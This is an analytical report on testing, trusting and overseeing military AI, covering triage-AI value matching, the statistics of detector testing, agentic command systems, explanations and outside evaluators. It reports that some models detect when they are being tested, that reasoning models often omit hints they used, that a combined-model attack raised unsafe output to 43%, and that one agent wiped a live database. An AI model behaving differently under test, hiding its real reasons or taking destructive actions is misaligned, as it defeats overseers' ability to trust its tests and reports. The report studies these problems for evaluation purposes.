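*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from 64 American military medical staff, most of them combat medics. When the medics chose between a matched AI and an ordinary one, they delegated to the matched one 85% of the time. Kitware gives the same figure as the target for the programme's second phase, which extends the work to cybersecurity. Similarity was much more weakly linked to trust ratings, with a correlation of about 0.22, so it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

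The medics also had to choose one of the AIs, so the 85% doesn't show that they would have delegated to either if they could have refused. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) let people refuse in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They gave 121 British and American adults three AI advisers for everyday moral dilemmas. Each adviser matched the person's values in its decision, its reasons or both. When choosing an adviser for new tasks, people turned down all three in 12% of cases if the AI would only advise them and in 38% if it would act for them, although the advisers' values were the same in both cases. The dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion, are not much like triage, but people would probably be at least as reluctant to delegate decisions over life and death.

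Britain has run trials using the programme's methods. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes how the Ministry of Defence's laboratory tested medics in Colchester and at Brize Norton in October 2025, first with scenarios on a computer and then in virtual reality. Participants reviewed decisions by a "medic", said whether they would delegate to it, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Concealing the AI isolates the effect of similarity well, but it also removes any reluctance medics would feel about delegating to a machine in real use. Dstl had not reported the findings when it published this account in March 2026.

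Agreement can be good evidence that a system works if the system reached its answer independently. Suppose a medic and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, they are right almost 99% of the time. An AI that copies the medic perfectly will always agree with the medic and still be right only 90% of the time. In the Moment builds in similarity between the AI and the medic, so the medic learns almost nothing about the AI's quality from its agreement.

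Choosing a delegate who shares your priorities is reasonable when those priorities are yours to choose. Defenders of the programme could argue that it is also the best option for these triage decisions, because they have no correct answer, but military medics often aren't free to set their own priorities. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers receive treatment. Medics must still choose who goes first when injuries are equally bad, but an AI should not help them favour their own unit more efficiently.

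An AI that shares a medic's priorities can still make a wrong diagnosis. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person would weigh an AI's values against its accuracy and the range of actions open to it. An AI that reliably spots internal bleeding but has slightly different priorities from the medic could save more people than one that shares the medic's priorities but misses the bleeding.

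Dstl hopes that an experienced medic's principles could guide others and save lives. That would mean matching the AI to the experienced medic, whoever uses it. But the results so far suggest that an inexperienced medic might prefer an AI matched to themselves.

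## Testing, and the argument from test results to use in war

Operators can learn when to rely on a system only if somebody knows how often it is wrong. Armed forces find this out through test and evaluation, in which testers gather evidence about a system's behaviour under stated conditions and judge it against stated criteria. But testers usually work on a training range or with stored images, so someone has to explain why the results should also hold in war.

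An assurance case consists of a claim that a system is acceptable for a use, the evidence for the claim, and the argument connecting the two. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process for building such a case for any American military AI system. Most of its authors worked in the Pentagon's AI office. The top-level claim is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks" while it operates within its defined scope. Nobody can test that directly, so developers break it down into smaller claims.

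The process does not specify how well a system has to perform or how much risk is acceptable. It also counts a system as "assured" once the relevant people have enough confidence in the top-level claim and accept the case for it. A poor system could therefore count as "assured" if its reviewers are easy to satisfy.

### One claim, worked through

Suppose an army wants software that looks for mobile missile launchers in drone video. (The numbers here are invented.) The claim might be that version 4, using daylight video from one type of camera over open farmland in clear weather, finds at least 90% of one type of launcher and mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 other vehicles for it. This claim doesn't cover night, forest, snow, camouflage nets or version 5. A commander who wants to use the software in any of these cases needs another claim, with its own evidence.

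The testers choose conditions that match the claim. They fly the same camera at the heights and angles that drone crews use, and film 200 launchers and 3,000 other vehicles. The other vehicles include tractors, tankers and timber lorries, in roughly the mix that crews would meet. The testers confirm what each vehicle is by walking up to it, and they keep the footage from the developers until the test.

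Testers need to measure both detections and false alarms, because a developer can improve one by making the other worse. For example, software that never raises an alert has no false alarms but detects nothing. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), which covers tests that a system passes only if it makes no mistakes, raises the possibility that developers have already adjusted the system to pass. The testers should therefore take both measurements with the same settings, and the army should keep those settings when it uses the system.

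Suppose the software finds 190 of the 200 launchers, or 95%. Allowing for luck, the testers can be 95% confident that the true detection rate is above about 91%, which supports the first half of the claim. The software also raises no false alarms among the 3,000 other vehicles, though its true false-alarm rate may not be zero. If that rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make that result even less likely. So the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

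The same reasoning works for any number of trials. If a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for estimating how common a side effect could be when no patient in a trial has had it, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The rule gives an upper bound of about 12% per flight for the two dozen or so X-62A flights before the Air Force Secretary's, even if none of them failed.

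A single false alarm would raise the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need about 4,700 vehicles instead of 3,000. They also have to set the rules in advance. If they plan to use 3,000 vehicles but add another 1,700 whenever there is exactly one false alarm, a system with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) compares four cautious ways to regain confidence in a driverless car's software after one failure, and under one of them no finite number of further successes is enough.

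The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 "vehicles" were 30 tractors filmed in 100 frames each, and the software judged each tractor the same way every time, the testers would have only 30 trials, and the upper bound would be about 10% instead of 0.1%. This problem is worse for the launchers, because an army may have access to only a few. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, points out that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are harder to get than pictures of pedestrians and streetlights.

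### Whether the test resembles the use

The results so far are about the vehicles in the test. To apply them to a war, the army has to argue that the software will meet similar vehicles in similar conditions.

The mix of cases in a test can change the measured accuracy even if the software stays the same. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives an example of software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs would measure 94% accuracy, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs would measure 86%. In Germany, where the ratio of dogs to cats is about 3 to 4, the software would be right 90.7% of the time. Testers can correct for a bad mix by reweighting their results, but they need to know the real mix, and nobody knows in advance what mix of vehicles a future war will involve.

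An average can also hide conditions in which a system performs poorly. Maven's accuracy was about 60% in US military tests but fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. A commander planning a winter operation needs the bad-weather figure. The rule of three applies to each condition separately, just as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies it to side effects in particular age groups. If only 100 of the 3,000 vehicles in the invented test were in light haze, the testers could rule out a false-alarm rate above 3% in those conditions, but they could not rule out a rate of 1%.

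Good test results may not carry over to different conditions, as the US Air Force found in 2021 with an experimental target recogniser. The software had learned from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When given data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, was more worried that the software was 90% confident in its answers. Its earlier good results were not evidence of how it would perform with the second sensor, and its confidence gave no warning of this. The angle and the number of missiles both changed, so Simpson's description doesn't show which of them caused the low accuracy.

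Unlike the weather, an enemy tries to defeat a detector. Once the enemy learns that the software struggles with launchers parked beside barns, it will park them there, and a detection rate measured across all farmland will be too high. More trials of the same kind would not help. The army has to limit its claim about detection to launchers in the open, test the tricks it expects, and watch for signs that the enemy has found others.

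### How rare targets produce false alarms

Software that is 95% accurate can raise mostly false alarms, as in the earlier example of 20 launchers among 1,000 vehicles. A much more accurate detector has the same problem when launchers are rarer. Suppose this detector finds 95% of launchers and mistakes 1 in 1,000 other vehicles for launchers, the highest rate that the test leaves plausible. The table shows its results for 100,000 vehicles.

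| Launchers among 100,000 vehicles | Launchers found | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 90 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 99 | 91% |
| 100 | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | 100 | 9% |

The software is equally good in every row, and in the last row it classifies 99.9% of vehicles correctly. About 1 in 16 vehicles in the test was a launcher, so almost every alert in the test was correct. A commander who expects the same when searching a province with ten launchers will greatly overestimate the share of alerts that are correct.

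For 90% of alerts in that province to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 95,000. To show this, the army would have to test the system on footage of roughly 280,000 vehicles without a false alarm, which is far more footage than any army will collect.

The detector could still be very useful. Checking about 110 alerts is much less work than checking 100,000 vehicles, and an analyst who dismisses a tractor loses only a minute. If the same alert goes straight to a missile unit, the unit could kill the driver. The claim should therefore specify what people do after an alert, and the testers should include that step in the test. They also shouldn't assume that the analyst's mistakes are independent of the software's, because the same lorry may well mislead both.

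### What different tests can show

The launcher test was a component test, in which testers examine one part of a system by itself. Component tests are cheap to repeat and produce the clearest numbers. They can't show whether the headquarters software puts the launcher at the right coordinates, or whether anyone acts on the alert in time.

Simulation allows far more trials, including rare and dangerous ones such as a mass missile attack during a communications failure. But a simulator contains only what its builders put into it. Developers who have too few real images of enemy missiles increasingly train software on artificial ones. If testers use images from the same generator, the software can do well on the test by learning the generator's quirks. Testing the software on a few hundred real images as well would help show whether the simulated results are believable.

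In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people try to make the system fail. Kapusta and colleagues describe how separate teams can overlook a weakness that none of them is responsible for finding. Security testers look for familiar software flaws, a safety board confirms that a robot's machinery is reliable, and neither checks whether a misleading pattern in front of the camera would make the robot move dangerously. One successful attack proves that the weakness exists, but not how often an enemy would manage to exploit it. A failed attack is reassuring only if the attackers were skilled and had enough time.

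Field exercises test the equipment, the network and tired people together. In an Air Force planning experiment that Breaking Defense described in September 2025, the AI's errors were subtle, such as failing to account for which sensor suited the weather. An expert might notice such a mistake when an automatic score would not. But exercises are expensive, so there are few trials. A division might make 40 important decisions in a week, and 40 without a failure would still be consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 7%.

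The US Army has tested a new command system called NGC2 both in exercises and in other ways. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the 4th Infantry Division used it for a week in a simulated battle at Fort Irwin, and that Army Cyber Command has assessed the system's defences over the past year. In recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. This shows that the tools can react, but to learn how well they protect the system, testers would need to plant compromised applications and count how many get through, and count how often the tools disable a harmless application that someone needs.

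Monitoring after fielding is the only one of these methods that uses data from the real war. Kapusta and colleagues want forces to track the system's performance, changes in the data it receives, operators' complaints and accidents. Monitoring can show that the video has become darker or that the software is raising twice as many alerts as last month, but not whether the alerts are correct, unless someone later finds out what was there.

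### Why agents are harder to test

A launcher detector produces one answer from one image, but an agentic system takes many steps and selects which sources to use. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, an agentic system for military commanders. It will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The main contractors are Palantir and Lumbra, a newer company, and the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners. The Pentagon says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders make every decision.

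Two months later, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing tests could support promises about such systems. They read 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then identified the assumptions behind each practice and arrived at eight, in four groups.

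| Group | What established tests assume |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each one; they know the inputs in advance; the system's connections to other tools and databases stay fixed |
| Stability | Repeated runs come from one stable process; old results hold until someone declares a change; the goal stays the same |
| Composability | The parts behave together as they did separately |
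| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to stop it |

Richard and colleagues conclude that agents weaken all eight. They use imagined command scenarios, not recorded failures, to illustrate what could go wrong.

To illustrate specifiability, they imagine an agent that recommends how to reassign units. It might recommend moving a maintenance unit between support areas, or moving the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts recommendations by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and might sample only the harmless one. Testing a list of the units and data feeds doesn't solve this, because the danger depends on what the agent does with them and when.

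In the stability scenario, an agent tracks ships at sea. When one officer relieves another, the agent passes on its observations and inferences without marking which is which. If it inferred on Monday that a contact was a fishing boat, Thursday's officer may think a sensor established this. Nobody repeats the tests because the software version hasn't changed, but the agent's accumulated memory now affects what it does. Wiping the memory would restore the system that the testers examined, but the navy wanted the agent for its ability to remember.

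Composability can fail when a planning agent assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three other agents. Each produces a plan that is sound on its own, but the supply plan assumes that the attack starts on Tuesday and the strike plan assumes Wednesday. Testing each agent separately would not find this conflict. Human staffs often catch such conflicts by talking to each other, but the planning agent has replaced those conversations.

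The clearest experimental evidence that Richard and colleagues cite on this point comes from outside the military. In a deliberate attack, combining two language models produced unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. This shows that safety tests of separate models don't establish how safe the models are in combination, although the experiment did not involve a military planning system.

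In the fourth scenario, the agent that reassigns units makes recommendations faster as the battle speeds up, so the officer has the least time for each one when mistakes matter most. A high approval rate wouldn't show that the officer is still reading the recommendations, so Richard and colleagues suggest recording rejections and the reasons for them.

Long tasks also make the statistics harder. If an agent takes 20 steps to make a plan, gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will produce a flawless plan only 82% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent. They probably won't be, because each step uses the results of earlier ones, so testers need to measure the error rate over complete runs. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 plans contains a serious error takes about 3,000 plans, and an expert may need hours to judge each.

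Testers could use another language model as the judge, but they would then have to test the judge too. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. They would use such judges to explore problems and decide what people should look at first, not to certify a system. Some recent models also detect when people are testing them, so good behaviour in a test may not continue in real use.

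The review infers the problems from descriptions of agents and test methods and reports no experiments. It uses public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. It is also unclear how much weight to give the finding that agents weaken all eight assumptions, since the review was looking for assumptions that agents put under strain. But the scenarios don't depend on that count. For example, an agent's memory could change its behaviour without a new software version, and a testing programme that repeats tests only after new versions would miss the change.

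### Claims narrow enough to support

Richard and colleagues argue that public evidence can't support a broad claim such as "this agent gives commanders reliable options", because nobody can list the situations the claim covers or say what a correct option would be in each. They do not conclude that agents are untestable. A narrower claim can leave out most of those situations.

One way to narrow a claim is to limit the agent's job. Makers of driverless cars specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself, then test it in a sample of those conditions. An army could similarly restrict an agent to recommending fuel deliveries within one division, using four named databases. Richard and colleagues warn that this is harder in war, because roads and weather are fairly stable and don't adapt to the car.

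Another way is to make claims about what the agent cannot do. A separate program can check each action before the agent carries it out, and block any that breaks a rule. In the scenario about reassigning units, the rule might be that no unit protecting the main attack moves without the commander's approval. The testers then need to show only that the checker recognises those units and that the agent can't bypass it, which is a much smaller job than predicting every recommendation the agent could make. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) mentions a company whose agent wiped a live database, the sort of action a rule could block. Rules don't help with dangers that nobody thought of, and "support the commander's intent" is too vague to turn into a rule.

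Testers can examine the steps an agent took as well as its final answer. An agent might reach the right conclusion about a convoy after consulting a database it had no permission to use, or after misreading two reports in ways that cancelled out. A test that marks only the conclusion would pass the agent in either case. Checking the steps is slow, but it can expose faults that would cause a wrong answer next time.

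A fourth kind of claim is about how much the agent's behaviour varies. Testers run the same task many times from the same starting point and measure how much the results differ. If two staffs give an agent identical information and get different plans, the commander should know whether that is normal. The measurement also helps testers distinguish real changes from random variation. According to research that Richard and colleagues cite, seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the variation between runs, so the apparent improvements could have been luck.

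All this depends on methods that are still immature. Many of the papers in the review are preprints, and nobody has validated the methods in military command. Richard and colleagues also largely leave out supervisability, because testing it requires experiments on people. So even a complete set of their narrow claims would not show that an officer can supervise the agent.

### When evidence should expire

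Kane and Chaudhry write that generative models have made the "test now, deploy forever" approach obsolete. A rifle that passed its tests last year is probably still a good rifle. An agent that passed last year may now have a new underlying model, more databases and a year of accumulated memories, and the enemy has had a year to study it. The old test results still describe the system the testers saw, but the argument from those results to the present system gets weaker.

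Richard and colleagues therefore want to define the conditions under which evidence expires and to name an owner for the uncertainty that remains. Someone must then keep renewing the decision to field a system. Kapusta and colleagues similarly call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when someone discovers an unexpected risk.

For the launcher detector, the evidence might expire after six months, or earlier if the army changes the camera or software, the first snow falls, or the enemy starts using a new decoy. The army wouldn't have to repeat all the testing. A new camera could require tests on another 3,200 vehicles, while a small change to the map display might require none. Medical device regulators already let manufacturers agree in advance on a limited range of changes, and Richard and colleagues suggest adapting this idea.

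An agent's memory changes all the time, so dates and version numbers are not enough to show whether its test results still apply. One proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as the testers approved it, and periodically give both copies the same sample of real tasks. If their answers diverge, the testers investigate. The fielded agent may have improved, since it has learned things that the frozen copy hasn't. A monitor that compares the agent only with its own recent behaviour could miss a slow decline, because the baseline would decline as well.

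Nobody yet knows how large a change should trigger a new test, and Richard and colleagues call this a primary unresolved issue. If the threshold is too low, units will keep losing a useful tool and start ignoring the warnings, but if it is too high, evidence will rarely expire, even after changes that make it unreliable. The army also has to decide what to do when evidence expires during a battle. Switching the system off could be more dangerous than leaving it on, so a better default may be to restrict it to uses where a person can check the result until someone repeats the test.

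### What the Pentagon has promised for Agent Network

When it announced Agent Network, the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. Both teams of researchers recommend testing that continues after fielding. The Pentagon also promised capabilities on "aggressive timelines", but did not say what the system would have to achieve to pass or what result would delay it. Such criteria may exist, since a press release is an unlikely place for them, but a legislator or an ally can't tell from the announcement what the promise commits the Pentagon to.

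The Pentagon has guidance that could supply the criteria. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the Pentagon's main rules for buying software are not very specific about how to decide whether an AI system is acceptable, particularly when its results vary or conditions change. Supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office, which also leads Agent Network, covers these points. In November the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office and said existing programmes would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

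The information AI gives commanders needs testing even if, as promised, commanders make every decision. An agent that scans intelligence and presents three options also leaves information out. The most important thing to measure is how often it misses something that should have changed the decision. Testers could hide known events in recorded intelligence and count how many the agent reports. They would need to do this separately for each command, since an agent that is good at spotting Russian troop movements could be bad at spotting Chinese naval movements.

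Tracking agents once they are in use may be harder than testing their first version. A Pentagon intelligence security official who is not directly involved in Agent Network told Defense One that many defence offices are starting to deploy agents and that people can build their own. The official called tracking how every agent performs a major challenge, and Defense One reports that governing them all will be nearly impossible. If that is right, the Pentagon will have to choose which agents need a full assurance case. An agent that gives a commander targeting options needs one, unlike an agent that books meeting rooms.

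### Fielding on incomplete evidence in wartime

Supporters of faster fielding can reply that armies never have complete evidence, and that waiting for it also gets people killed. In the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official and the lead author of the West Point study, said the Pentagon's access to advanced AI was a necessity and "long overdue". She was talking about access, not about skipping tests, but the point about delay applies to both. If soldiers are dying because analysts can't find launchers quickly enough, a mediocre detector today may be better than an excellent one next year.

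This argument can be right, and the amount of evidence it needs can be calculated. Suppose that undetected launchers kill ten people a day and the new software would halve this, but would also lead to 100 extra strikes a day, and that each strike on the wrong vehicle kills four people. The software then saves lives overall if fewer than 1.25% of the extra strikes are wrong. By the rule of three, 240 correct recommendations in a row, in realistic trials, would be enough to show this with 95% confidence. Urgency therefore reduces the number of trials needed, but even this calculation requires some. The real threshold could be much stricter, because the law of war limits how far commanders may trade civilians' lives for soldiers'.

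The calculation also needs a figure for how well the current method works. A general who says that the software is better than nothing should have to show that the alternative is nothing. If analysts already find most of the launchers, the software's benefit is small and its errors matter more. The need also has to be for the particular use, so an urgent need to find launchers does not justify using the same product to identify individual people.

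Some tests are so quick that urgency rarely justifies skipping them. Once an army has 3,200 labelled images, it can run a new version of the detector on them in an afternoon. A brigade exercise takes months to arrange, so postponing it is easier to justify. Skipping evaluation to get a model into use sooner can also defeat that purpose. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then bypass it, which is a particular risk when the Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days.

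Ukraine needs military AI as urgently as any country, yet it has kept some limits on its use. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it always leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator, according to Air Force Times. These are the companies' own accounts, and an operator with a poor video link may not be able to check much. But they suggest that a country can field AI quickly while restricting what it does.

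A commander who fields a system early should therefore write down which tests are missing, restrict the system to the uses that need it most, and state what would make them stop using it. The approval should have an end date. Otherwise an exception made in the first week of a war could still be the only basis for using the system years later, when there has been time to test it.

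## What decision-makers can see of a system and its maker

Most people who use a military AI system never see its tests, so their trust depends on what else the developer and the armed forces let them see. An operator might get a reason for a single output, such as why the software labelled a lorry as a missile launcher. Commanders and testers can use documents that describe the system's data and known failures. Investigators need logs of what the system and its users did. A minister doesn't have time to study any of this and might rely on outsiders who have examined the developer's tests.

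### Whether explanations improve decisions

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was an early sponsor of explainable AI. It ran a programme from 2017 to 2021 and considered such AI essential if "warfighters" were to work with AI partners, according to *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025). The agency hoped that soldiers who could see why a system produced an output would know when to doubt it.

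Experiments have mostly not supported that hope. Vaccaro and colleagues' review found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, and newer studies help to show why. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the US Army's research laboratory, asked 320 people online to judge from a table of facts whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and some also saw its written explanation, which was neutral, fairly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

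The explanations didn't measurably change how often people were right, but they made people follow the model more, whether it was right or wrong. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive versions may also have slowed people down and made them worse at telling good predictions from bad. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which is more feedback than most commanders get. But they already had all the facts in front of them, so the explanations could only offer arguments about those facts. An explanation might help more if it pointed an officer to an intercepted call they hadn't heard.

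Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, then its explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that people's improved understanding and greater trust partly explained why they over-relied on an AI that explained itself.

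Much military software combines several kinds of data, so a designer might show the officer what the software concluded from each kind. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 240 people who judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI. Some people saw only the AI's combined advice, while others also saw what it had concluded from photographs and from technical specifications. Seeing the separate conclusions made people follow the advice more often when the two agreed, but had no effect when they disagreed.

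The researchers set the AI to be right 75% of the time in both cases, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was good. It was reasonable for people to take it as a good sign, since independent sources that agree usually deserve more trust, but they couldn't tell whether it meant anything here. In a headquarters, the drone video and the intelligence file may agree only because an analyst read the file before labelling the video. Ignoring the disagreement did no harm in the experiment, but with real intelligence, a conflict between two sources may be the best available sign of a mistake.

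In the same experiment, written explanations also made people follow the AI's advice more often, whether or not it was correct. Their decisions became more accurate only because the AI was usually right.

That sort of gain becomes a loss when most of the advice is wrong. Suppose an explanation makes people accept 5 percentage points more of all advice, right or wrong. If 75 out of 100 recommendations are right, people accept about four more right ones and one more wrong one. But in the province with ten launchers, only 9% of the launcher detector's alerts were correct, so the same explanation would make people accept ten extra false alerts for every extra correct one.

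Explanations are more promising when people can check them. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that reliance depends more on whether people can verify a claim for themselves. The claim "Military vehicles entered this compound at 06:10" is useful if the video clip is attached, because an analyst can watch it, but nobody can check "activity consistent with a headquarters" in two minutes.

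Mishra and colleagues also suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict, and telling users what a conflict means for the system's reliability. But users would soon learn that no warning means the conclusions agree, so the false reassurance might return. A force could test this by recording operators' decisions before and after they see an explanation, as *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) does for people protecting drones from cyberattack. The force should count separately how often operators correct a wrong decision and how often they abandon a right one.

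### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A language model's explanation can leave out what determined its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

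Something similar could happen with targets. According to research that Mishra and colleagues cite, some models that read both text and pictures answer largely from what they have learned about language and disregard the picture. Such a model might report a launcher because reports about that kind of site usually mention launchers, then give the shape of the vehicle in the picture as its reason. An analyst who read that explanation would think the report was based on the picture.

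Asking a language model for a different style of explanation may change its answer. Marusich and colleagues gave their model 58 cases from each of two datasets and varied only the style they requested. Its predictions differed in two cases in one dataset and three in the other. Some of that could be chance, because language models can answer the same prompt differently each time.

Testers can check whether a model's answer depends on the evidence it cites by removing that evidence. If the model cites video footage, they can replace it with footage of an empty field and see whether the answer changes. A commander has no time to do this, but could use a figure for how often the answer changed in these tests. If it rarely changed, the commander should ignore the model's stated reasons and judge the model only by its error rate.

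### Documents and logs

A commander won't read a 200-page technical file, and an investigator can't do much with a one-page summary. The records they need look more like this:

| | What the documents should contain | What the logs should contain |
|---|---|---|
| **Commander** | The approved uses, the conditions in which the system fails, and when the evidence expires | Recent errors in this area, and how often analysts rejected the system's alerts |
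| **Tester** | Where the training data came from, earlier results, and every change since the last test | The inputs and settings needed to run a case again |
| **Investigator** | Which version the force approved, and who accepted its known faults | What the system showed, to whom and when, and what each person did next |

Suppose a missile hits a building that used to be a barracks and is now a clinic. The investigator needs to see what the commander's screen showed at the time, including the date on the intelligence file. If someone has corrected the file since the strike and the system kept only the new version, the commander will look careless for missing a clinic that the screen never showed. With an agentic system, the investigator also needs the agent's memory at the time and a list of the databases it searched, to tell whether the agent failed to find the clinic or found it and did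 not report it.

American and British policy covers some of this in general terms. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI call for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Its 2023 Responsible AI Toolkit turns the principles into steps for project teams, one of which is "Log for Traceability". Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 defence ministry directive on dependable AI, applies the ministry's principles, including one on understanding. The American principle calls for "appropriate understanding" among "relevant personnel", and the British one is worded almost identically. This wording leaves open who is relevant and how much they should understand. A project might comply by producing long documentation that no commander reads, and the Pentagon's responsible AI office was understaffed and not well placed to notice.

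Logs can also change the behaviour they record. If superiors punish analysts for approving targets in 20 seconds, analysts can leave each target on the screen for two minutes while they do something else. The recorded review times would be longer, without any improvement in the decisions. Recording whether an analyst opened the video is more informative, as is occasionally checking whether they noticed something that trainers had planted in it.

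### Why buyers see less than developers

An enemy who knew about a system's failures could exploit them, which is a good reason to keep a list of failures from the public, but not from a commander with the right clearance. Classification can also separate people who need to talk to each other. The engineers who understand the model may not be allowed to review a strike that went wrong, and the officers who saw it may not know what to ask the engineers.

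Companies also have trade secrets. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not share the unredacted version because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The report wasn't about military AI, but a legislator who asks a defence company for evidence after the event would be in a similar position. A defence ministry has more leverage if it demands access before it signs the contract. Once a system has replaced the alternatives, as Maven has replaced several, the ministry's threat to stop using it is less believable.

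Contracts can restrict evaluators as well as buyers. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. Readers of such a report can't know what is missing unless the evaluator is free to tell them.

Vendors also update their models, sometimes faster than anyone can rewrite the documents. An investigator who wants to reproduce a recommendation that led to a death needs the version of the model that produced it, which the vendor may have withdrawn. A military contract could require the vendor to announce every change and keep old versions for several years.

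In a system like Maven, no single company's documents describe the whole product, because Palantir's software surrounds language models that other companies built. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, made the related point, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the surrounding software. Good software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Even an excellent safety report from the model's developer therefore gives a commander only part of the information they need.

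### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 both companies agreed to let outsiders examine them from the inside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for this. Outsiders used to test a model mostly just before it went on sale. By then its developer might have been using it internally for months, and some of the worst failures could happen during that time. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't see by testing the model.

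Anthropic went further than OpenAI on access for independent evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same in September, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes a pilot with four organisations, each with its own subject. Two of them have published their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms for Apollo.

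| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People and time** | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| **Access** | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
| **Company's power over the report** | Can't veto findings; can require redactions in set categories | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions; allows no published results on internal-only models |
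| **What evaluators can say about the limits** | Whether findings depended on redacted evidence | How redactions affected the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

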